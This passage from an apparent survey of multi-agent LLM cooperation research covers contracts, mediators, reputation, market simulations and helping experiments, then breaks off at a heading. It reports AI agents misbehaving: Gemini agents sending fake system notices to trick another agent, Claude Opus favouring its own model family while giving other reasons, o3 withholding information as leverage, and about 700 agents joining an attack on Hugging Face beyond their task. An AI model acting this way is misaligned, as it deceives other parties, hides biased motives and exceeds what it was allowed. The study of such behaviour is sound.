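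Reputation can support cooperation among players who keep changing partners. If every new partner can see a player's record and defects against known traitors, a player who betrays someone loses as much as it would in a repeated game with one partner, so cooperation is worthwhile under the same conditions. The record must also show whom the player faced and what those opponents had done before. Otherwise, a player who defects only against traitors would look bad, even though it deserves a good reputation.

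Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The mechanisms do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its plan at any point, even after an unexpected move, so players would carry out their threats. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires full records that include partners' partners. However, it is also stable for everyone to defect and refuse every contract, so the proof does not show that players will cooperate.

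### The CoopEval experiments

CoopEval tests whether models find the better outcome in practice. It uses the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. Its public goods game has three players with 1 point each and multiplies contributions by 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise, both get the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other, so undercutting the other seller by 1 earns more than matching their price. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but if the investor trusts a partner who keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

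The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. All have since had stronger successors. The models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels so that models would be less likely to recognise a famous game.

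The repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and players saw the last three rounds. One form of reputation showed a partner's own recent games, and the other also showed the earlier games of that partner's past partners, and so on. Players wrote the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, everyone voted for all the proposals they approved of, and a random draw settled ties. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it, while each player could decide separately whether to delegate to the mediator.

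In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
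| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average score, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, and repetition did best in the trust game. A different choice of games could therefore change the order of the top three, but both forms of reputation scored below the other mechanisms in every game.

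A high average can also hide individual models' losses. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone contributes. This is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude's average is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice when contracts were available, so that it lost points against models that occasionally defected.

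### Why some mechanisms worked better than others

Once everyone has signed a good contract, a player can choose by comparing its own payoffs, without predicting what the others will do. Only one player needs to propose a good contract, because the vote can select it. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did.

With a mediator, players must still decide whether to delegate to it, and weaker models often got this wrong. Claude and the two versions of Gemini averaged between 0.85 and 0.87 with mediators, while Qwen averaged 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

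Reputation requires much more interpretation. A player has to read a partner's history, work out what it implies about the partner, and consider how future partners will read its own move. Models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in their reasoning for 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

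In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. This would explain why the fuller records led to less cooperation. But the experiment also favoured contracts and mediators, because agents could in effect discuss them by proposing and voting, while they had no way to agree on how to judge one another's records. Tewolde accepts that other versions of reputation might do better.

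The short records are a less likely explanation. The proof for reputation assumes unlimited records, and the players saw only three rounds. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied the record length in the prisoner's dilemma, shorter records tended to produce more cooperation.

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

People may replace agents that earn little with copies of those that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which models that score well against the current population take a growing share of it. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With repetition, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts it reached 1.00. There is no comparable result for reputation.

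Mechanisms make selection favor cooperators instead of defectors because they reduce the payoff from defection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-best model in the initial population but the second-worst after selection, because the partners it had depended on became rarer. This shift toward cooperation is encouraging for marketplace designers, since users could choose cooperative agents out of self-interest. However, the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models, so it didn't allow anyone to build a new agent that exploits a mechanism's weaknesses.

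### Contracts for a longer task

CoopEval's contracts only attach a payment to each action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could negotiate more complex terms. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a red square uses up a red chip, and entering a blue square uses up a blue chip. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the green squares at the start and goal. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

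The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to keep 32% of promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Before the game, the players could negotiate a contract. In one version, another model turned their agreement into a list of the squares each player would pay for, and the game made these payments automatically. This raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

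On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed help with 2. Players with ordinary-language contracts did worse because they made fewer additional deals afterwards. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if it makes players think they have already solved the problem.

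On some boards, one player, Red, could reach the goal alone, while the other, Blue, needed at least one of Red's chips. Suppose Blue needs exactly one. If they don't cooperate, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets 0. If Red uses a chip to cover one of Blue's moves, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75, so Red has no selfish reason to help. But if Blue gives Red 10 points in return, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, and both do better than they would without cooperating.

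Models rarely used their bargaining position this well. Without contracts, no model got both players above what they could have achieved alone on these boards. Automatic payment contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's, so Red has little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble planning a contract and a new route at the same time. Most results come from one game per board. None of the models was a leading one, so a stronger model might find these deals.

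### A market with courts and sanctions

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a wider range of mechanisms in a simulated market. The market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each could produce one of three goods but needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made, and a unit was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered with their neighbours, and an agent could defect by taking the goods it was offered and delivering nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always defected, until there were 16 of them.

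The table gives the average points of the honest agents.

| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions by other agents | 189 | 685 |

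Mediation again did best. If both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, it carried out the trade and neither side could cheat. The regulator produced lower total gains but divided them most evenly.

Unlike in CoopEval, contracts did worse than no mechanism. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without any mechanism. They had to propose, review and sign each contract before trading, and they rejected or ignored about 30% of the proposals. Even with a 6-point penalty for breach, they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms mostly leave out the burden of using them, and in this market the extra steps alone may have been enough to discourage trade.

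The two studies also had different baselines. In CoopEval, players without a mechanism met once and knew nothing about each other. In the market, agents dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and could see how often each partner had cheated. Contracts had less to add there because the agents already had repetition and a kind of reputation.

Ng and Shen argue that sanctions failed because agents free-rode, each leaving others to spend the 1 point needed to take 3 from a cheat. They argue that filing fees similarly discouraged agents from going to court. These explanations seem incomplete, because a mechanism that nobody uses should have little effect on earnings. But honest agents with sanctions or courts earned far less than those without any mechanism, even in the first 50 rounds, before the saboteurs arrived. Agents may have wasted points punishing one another, or the extra options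 may have changed how they traded.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple saboteurs with model-driven ones and tried to break the mediated market. The most damaging version cited real trades alongside accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else, and flooded honest agents with tempting proposals. The honest agents' earnings fell by 13%, but the market survived. Another version raised their earnings by 14%. Each condition had only one run, so chance could explain both changes and the smaller gaps in the table.

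### Cooperating with a similar agent

Another approach is to leave the payoffs unchanged and tell each agent how similar the other agent is to it. Hofstadter's argument for cooperation applies if two players are likely to make the same choice. Suppose a partner matches a player's choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then scores 2b points on average and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 0.5. A player who considers only what their choice causes would defect whatever the value of b.

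In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In their reasoning, they usually cited their own payoff rather than the good of both players. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 7 of 10 trials, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout.

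A similarity score is useful only if it predicts how the other agent will act, and most models didn't check this. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as mostly meaningless. Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. After reading one another's answers and explanations on a hard exam, they rated one another as highly similar even though their answers often differed. An agent could exploit this by falsely claiming to be similar.

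Kundu and colleagues also had the models play with similarity scores calculated from their real behavior. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on moral or personality questions, but almost none when they were based on the hard exam. When the models judged for themselves how similar they were, they achieved 40% to 80%, depending on the questions and on what they saw of each other's answers.

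On this basis, Kundu and colleagues rank similarity among the three best mechanisms, and its strongest version equal to contracts. But their results come only from the prisoner's dilemma, while the CoopEval results they compare them with are averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition achieved 77% and mediation 83%, so even the best similarity scores were slightly lower than mediation's. The two studies also used different models, so any ranking is rough.

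### Who would enforce the agreements?

In these experiments, the software that ran the game also enforced the agreements. Agents that make deals for real people would need someone else to do this. Courts may be able to, because although the law doesn't generally recognise an agent as a person, the people or companies behind it may still be liable, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. *The Agent Economy* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that courts can't enforce such deals because nobody can sue an agent. A bigger problem is that courts are slow and compensation can't undo every harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming an arbitrator and a cancellation period for valuable deals, but accepts that such remedies work only at human speed.

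*The Agent Economy* proposes smart contracts instead. These are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. They work for conditions that a program can check, such as whether a payment arrived, but not for judging whether a report is any good. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that an AI judge could assess this, but both sides would then have to trust the judge.

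Ciliberto and colleagues propose a stricter system that prevents breaches of contract. Suppose a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most €2,000, in hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each booking, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that it respects these limits. A program checks the proof and makes the booking only if the proof is correct. The program also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that the work is complete. Neither side has to trust the other's agent, but both must trust the checking software and its description of what each tool does. They also have to choose who rates the hotels, and the system will enforce the contract even if it misstates what the family wants.

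Whoever runs the enforcement system may have a stake in the outcome. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town where agents from three organisations could rob or attack one another. When one organisation ran the system honestly, the system prevented all crime. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents could have struck back or proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, but they did neither. A shared record that every organisation checked for itself prevented the crimes and the false convictions in 10 runs. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system behind this record, and the agents had no means of attacking it.

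The same study casts doubt on whether penalties deter crime. When the town punished crimes, the median offender committed another within an hour of game time. Most of this evidence concerns a single agent, whose instructions encouraged crime and who received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one experiment. Still, a penalty only works if the agent takes it into account, unlike a mediator that carries out a trade or a system that blocks a forbidden action.

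*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that reputation works only if agents have lasting identities. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that could change its name after every betrayal would get 3 points a round from trusting strangers, while an honest agent would get 2.

An enforcer must also decide which agreements it should enforce. A binding contract would have made the sellers' agreement in Anthropic's pricing game harder to break, at their customers' expense. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but an automatic system would enforce them unless its designers ruled them out. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" listing each system's guarantees, test results and known safety failures.

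## Do models help others when helping is free?

Contracts and mediators work by removing the reward for selfishness. If that reward were the only obstacle to cooperation, agents with nothing to gain by refusing would help without a contract or mediator. Much everyday work involves this kind of help, such as forwarding a file, which takes almost no effort and may save a colleague an afternoon. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether models help in such cases when instructed to.

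### A company with 100 pieces of information

Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information from a set of 100, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. An agent that has all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000 of simulated revenue, and then gets a new task.

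A public directory lists which agent holds which piece of information, and agents can make unlimited requests, replies and submissions each turn. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so sending never lowers its revenue and the task is not a social dilemma. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to send information or to withhold it, but Yadav and colleagues gave every agent a reason to send by telling it to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

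The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Requests made in one round lead to submissions in the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents can therefore finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. Simple programs that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because information spreads over time and later tasks need fewer requests. Yadav and colleagues used this figure as the ceiling.

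### Separating willingness from skill

Low revenue could mean that agents refuse to share, or that they are bad at asking for information and submitting tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game to separate these explanations. In one, software made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

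| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

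In the normal game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both look like poor cooperators, but for opposite reasons. o3 came close to the maximum score when software supplied the replies, but automating its requests made no difference, so its weakness was in sharing rather than in asking or submitting. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software made the requests and badly when it made them itself, so it shared when asked but was bad at asking.

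Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. The correlation between a model's result and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, was 0.16. But eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. A stronger model can still do worse than a weaker one, since o3 completed 34 tasks and the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

### Were the agents really unwilling?

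Automating requests cut o3-mini's result from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini's from 39% to 19%, even though it leaves the agents with less work. These drops from the first column to the middle one suggest that the middle column measures more than willingness to share.

Overload is one possible explanation, because the software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. In this version, o3-mini still answered 77% of requests truthfully, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, compared with 95% in the normal game. o3 submitted only 43% of such tasks, although it submitted all of them when software handled the replies. Some of the shortfall therefore came from agents not submitting tasks they had the information to complete.

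The reasoning in the agents' private notes gives more direct evidence of unwillingness, at least for o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer others' requests first, to build goodwill.

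The same search found such phrases in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, even though the model averaged just 27 tasks in the runs the notes came from. Yadav and colleagues classify o3-mini, like o3, as failing to cooperate, but its notes don't suggest that it withheld information on purpose.

Even o3 may have partly misunderstood the rules. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. Yadav and colleagues' prompt told agents to "transfer" information and did not say that the sender keeps a copy, though agents could have noticed that the piece stayed on their list. An agent that believed this could hold back pieces it needed while still trying to help the group.

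### Rules, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added the best policy to the prompt as three short rules: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. This raised GPT-5-mini's result from 79 to 157 tasks, DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166, and o3's from 34 to 63.

The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. With this bonus, o3 completed 100 tasks, nearly three times as many as before but still less than half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini completed 137.

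Yadav and colleagues interpret the rules as helping models that lack skill and the bonus as helping models that lack willingness. This fits o3 but not GPT-5-mini, which seemed skilled but unwilling in the decomposition, yet gained more from the rules. One rule told agents to send what others requested, so the rules may also have changed agents' willingness to share.

The third remedy hid the other agents' revenues, in case seeing them made agents competitive. GPT-5-mini's task count rose to 117, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 132 to 112, a drop that could be due to chance. This version also removed public notices and the agents' own earlier notes, so it's unclear which change mattered.

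Each team consisted of copies of one model, so an o3 agent that held back information had nine partners inclined to do the same. The experiment doesn't show how o3 would do among more helpful partners. Larger teams were often less efficient. With 20 agents, the maximum rose to about 400 tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 completed only 82, about as many as with ten.

All eight models date from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Two later studies test newer models, but in situations where helping leaves the helper worse off.

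### When one agent pays and another benefits

An agent that checks a colleague's plan for errors spends its own time and may get little credit. The economist Bengt Holmström described this problem in his theory of moral hazard in teams. Work whose benefit to the team outweighs the effort can still not be worthwhile for the person doing it, who makes all the effort but gets only part of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this theory into a game.

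Two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and doing so incurs a fee, k, and means giving up a small task of its own worth 0.35 points. It can then post a warning. Each agent gets 0.15 points for making the right choice and another 0.50 if both do.

If both agents look up the danger and warn each other, each gets 0.65 − k. If neither does, each gets 0.35 from its own task, so helping is better for both when k is below 0.30. But an agent that receives a warning without giving one gets 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, which is more than 0.65 − k when k is above 0.15. The game is therefore a social dilemma when k is between 0.15 and 0.30.

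OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the danger 98.9% of the time when the fee, k, was 0.15, 70% when it was 0.30 and 4.4% when it was 0.40. It stopped helping near the point where help no longer benefited the pair, well after a selfish player would have stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, helping 45.6% of the time at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Claude Fable 5 helped only 55.6% of the time even with no fee and 5.6% at 0.15, and its teams did not succeed at any fee.

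Malenfant then replaced the agent's partner with a program that always used the warning correctly, so the agent's help was certain to work. The two shared a team reward of 1 point, and Malenfant varied the agent's share. Helping raises the agent's own score only if its share is larger than 0.35 plus the fee, k. If the fee is 0.10 and the agent's share is 0.30, the agent loses 0.15 points by helping, while its partner gains at least 0.70. The pair's total rises, but both gain only if the partner gives something back.

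GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose the option that gave it the higher score. It never helped when helping would lower its score by 0.05 points, and always helped when helping would raise it by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, did nearly the same. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own score, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both models always correctly identified which choice would give them the higher score, so miscalculation doesn't explain why they helped. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the partner from the unsafe option.

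A small loss did not make Opus more likely to help. When helping would lose it only 0.05 points, Opus helped in 14.8% of decisions, less often than its average over all losses. Fable helped least of the three models in the full game but most in the scripted one. It may have been more willing to give up points when its help was certain to work, but Malenfant did not test this. A tester who used only one version of the game would misjudge how readily Fable helps.

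A team can also succeed in this game without anyone helping. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. Its teams' success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which it looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always been the one with the highest listed value, so the agents could avoid it without a warning. When Malenfant made the option with the lowest value unsafe instead, their success rate fell to zero.

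### Giving up one's own work

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied help in more realistic settings in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*. They use "welfare regard" to mean a disposition to consider how one's actions benefit or harm another model, for that model's own sake. They measured only whether behavior was consistent with this disposition, since an agent could also share for other reasons, and it remains uncertain whether models have any welfare.

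Some of the seven settings test whether an agent comforts another, such as a subordinate who has had an abusive code review. Three test sharing. In each, one agent has just enough of a resource to finish its own work, while another has none and can't offer anything in return.

In the first setting, the agents share a computing cluster. The first agent, which has access, has six 18-minute jobs, and the other has six 3-minute jobs. In the second, they share capacity for testing software. If the first agent gives up two of its six batches, the other can finish all twelve of its own. In the third, they buy supplies for one department. If the first agent gives up one of its six items, the other can buy all eight of the cheaper items on its list. The table shows the average share of jobs that agents gave up in the first setting and how often they shared in the other two.

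| Model | Computing jobs given up | Shared testing capacity | Shared purchasing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86.0% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98.0% | 3.6% |

Opus was the least generous model with testing capacity and the most generous with money, while GPT-5.5 fell from 95% with testing capacity to 3% with money. Differences in the instructions may explain part of this. The purchasing agents were told to complete their assigned task, and GPT-5.5 repeatedly refused to share because doing so would leave its list incomplete. The testing agents were told only to do what the situation called for. The settings also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess, but it is another case where following instructions can look like unwillingness to help.

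Averaged over all seven settings, Opus showed apparent regard 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. This average combines acts as different as consoling an agent and giving away a budget, so it is a poor guide to how a model will share resources.

### How cost and need affect help

Cassel and colleagues directly varied how much a model had to give up to help, but only for Opus. Opus monitored conversations in which one agent insulted another, and intervening could leave other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when this meant skipping at most one other review. The rate fell to 68.3% when it meant skipping 10 reviews, 48.3% for 30 and 18.3% for 200.

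These figures cover three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, Opus intervened at least 80% of the time at every cost level. The cost also fell on other conversations, not on Opus, so intervening less often may have been a sensible use of its time rather than selfishness.

In another test, Opus had to choose between finishing its own task and replying to an agent that was working on a difficult proof. It replied in at most 1.3% of cases when the agent expressed moderate frustration or less. When the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was starting to doubt itself, Opus replied in 94.7% of cases. This sharp threshold directs help to agents that seem to need it, but another agent could exploit it by exaggerating its frustration.

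Some agents tried to deceive others into helping. On the computing cluster, waiting Gemini agents sent ten messages disguised as system notices, telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The recipients generally recognised the trick.

### Favouring one's own model family

Opus shared testing capacity with another Opus agent in 75% of sessions and with other models in 26%. For the purchasing budget, the figures were 45% and 21%. Opus agents might ask more persuasively than other models, so Cassel and colleagues ran 320 more purchasing sessions in which they sometimes gave Opus a false name for the other agent. Opus shared in 55.0% of sessions when it saw the name Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.6% when it saw GPT-5.5. The other agent's real model made almost no difference (Opus shared in 36.9% of sessions with Opus and 38.8% with GPT-5.5).

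Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with a similar player can't justify this preference, because the other agent had nothing to give back. Opus usually didn't mention the preference openly. It mostly described sharing as efficient when the other agent had the Claude name, but mostly said it had to focus on its own task when the agent had another name, although the budget and prices were the same. In a repeat with two Opus agents, summaries of Opus's private reasoning mentioned the other agent's identity in half the sessions.

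The other models did not share this preference consistently. Across all five, agents were not significantly more generous to their own model in any of the three sharing settings. Gemini offered help with the difficult proof to another Gemini agent in 60% of sessions and to other models in 21%. Grok shared testing capacity with another Grok agent half the time and with other models 97.5% of the time. Grok agents asked for capacity less often, which may explain much of that gap.

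A bias like Opus's would affect people as well as agents. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT agents than to those represented by Claude agents. Those customers might never find out why, because the lender's agent could give an ordinary business reason for each refusal.

Helping other agents can also harm outsiders. Cassel and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which about 700 agents joined even though it was outside their assigned task. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. It is unclear whether the agents were concerned for one another or saw themselves as parts of a single larger agent.

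## Can models cooperate with unfamiliar partners?

The ten employees in Yadav and colleagues' company were all copies of one model, as were the members of most groups that shared a lake or contributed to a public good. A model that does well with copies of itself may still fail with unfamiliar partners, and deployed agents seldom choose their partners.

The card game Hanabi gives a simple example. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and must lay cards in order using a few hints about colours and numbers. Two players who have practised together may agree that a hint about colour also means "play your newest card". This lets them pass on more information than the rules seem to allow, which raises their scores. A newcomer who takes the same hint literally will keep the card, although neither player has made a mistake.

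Suppose half of all pairs settle on "play your newest card" during practice and the other half on "play your oldest". Every player does well with their own partner. But if the players switch partners at random, about half of the new pairs will misunderstand each other. This problem would show up in cross-play, where a model is tested with other models, but not in self-play, where it is tested with copies of itself.

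Self-play can also hide differences between agents in social dilemmas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 points a round when playing with a copy of itself, and so does an agent that plays tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, the first agent gets 0 points and the second gets 9.

### Keeping some partners for the test

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, with partners they did not meet in training. Researchers test image-recognition programs in the same way, on pictures held back from training. The paper gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority or the majority on the road. The cars must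 therefore be able to deal with both strangers and one another.

Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate (the simulated world and its rules) with a background population (a set of partners fixed by the experimenter). Agents may practise in the substrate for any length of time, but they first meet the background population in the test. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the background agents, and in visitor mode they are the minority. A further mode fills every place with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The main score is the average reward of the tested agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

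Surprisingly, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with new partners than agents trained to maximise their own. This may be because an agent whose training partners all work for the common good never learns to deal with a partner that exploits it.

### How to win without cooperating

Unfamiliar partners make a test harder, but they don't guarantee that it rewards cooperation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four Melting Pot games. In one, players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. The background players included programs with particular habits, such as cleaning only while others clean. In the final phase, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier method.

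The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each of the four games, including rules for telling its own copies from strangers, and did no learning. Many high-scoring entries left the background players with low scores. In a game about territory, two copies of one entry eliminated the only stranger, then shared the land peacefully.

The main score included only the tested agents' rewards, so this counted as a success. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should also measure what happens to the background players. They also found that the final scenarios resembled the practice ones more than expected, which helped teams that had tailored their agents to a few situations.

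### The Concordia protocol

Smith and colleagues applied Melting Pot's method to language models in Concordia, a simulated world that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and another language model, the game master, determines what happens. As in Melting Pot, the protocol combines a substrate with a background population and tests each agent as both resident and visitor.

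The protocol also limits the tests to situations where an agent does well only if it finds mutual gains. Whether a situation qualifies depends on the partners as well as the rules. One of Concordia's substrates is a labour dispute, in which workers can strike for higher pay or keep working. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, five workers earn 2 coins a day. On the first day, each chooses whether to strike, and strikers lose that day's pay. If at least four strike, the boss raises everyone's pay to 6 coins on the second day. Otherwise it stays at 2.

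Each worker earns 4 coins over the two days if nobody strikes and 6 if everybody does. In visitor mode, the tested agent is one worker among four background workers, and its earnings depend on what they do.

| Background workers | Visitor strikes | Visitor works |
|---|---|---|
| All four strike | 6 | 8 |
| Three strike, one works | 6 | 4 |
| None strike | 2 | 4 |

The visitor gains by cooperating only in the middle row. In the top row, the strike succeeds without the visitor, so a score based on earnings would reward free-riding. In the bottom row, striking is pointless, and a good agent should recognise this. Testers measuring cooperation therefore have to choose the background workers as carefully as the rules.

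Resident mode tests whether a group can keep cooperating when one outsider doesn't. Four copies of the tested agent work alongside one background worker. Suppose this worker never strikes. If all four copies strike, each earns 6 coins and the free-rider earns 8. If one copy refuses because the free-rider benefits without striking, the strike fails. That copy earns 4 coins and the other three earn 2 each, for an average of 2.5, which is less than if none of them had struck.

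The real scenario lasts several days, wages can fall as well as rise, and the workers can talk to one another and to a labour organiser. An agent in the middle row would first have to find out how many colleagues intend to strike, and an agent in the bottom row might be able to persuade some of them.

### The 2024 contest

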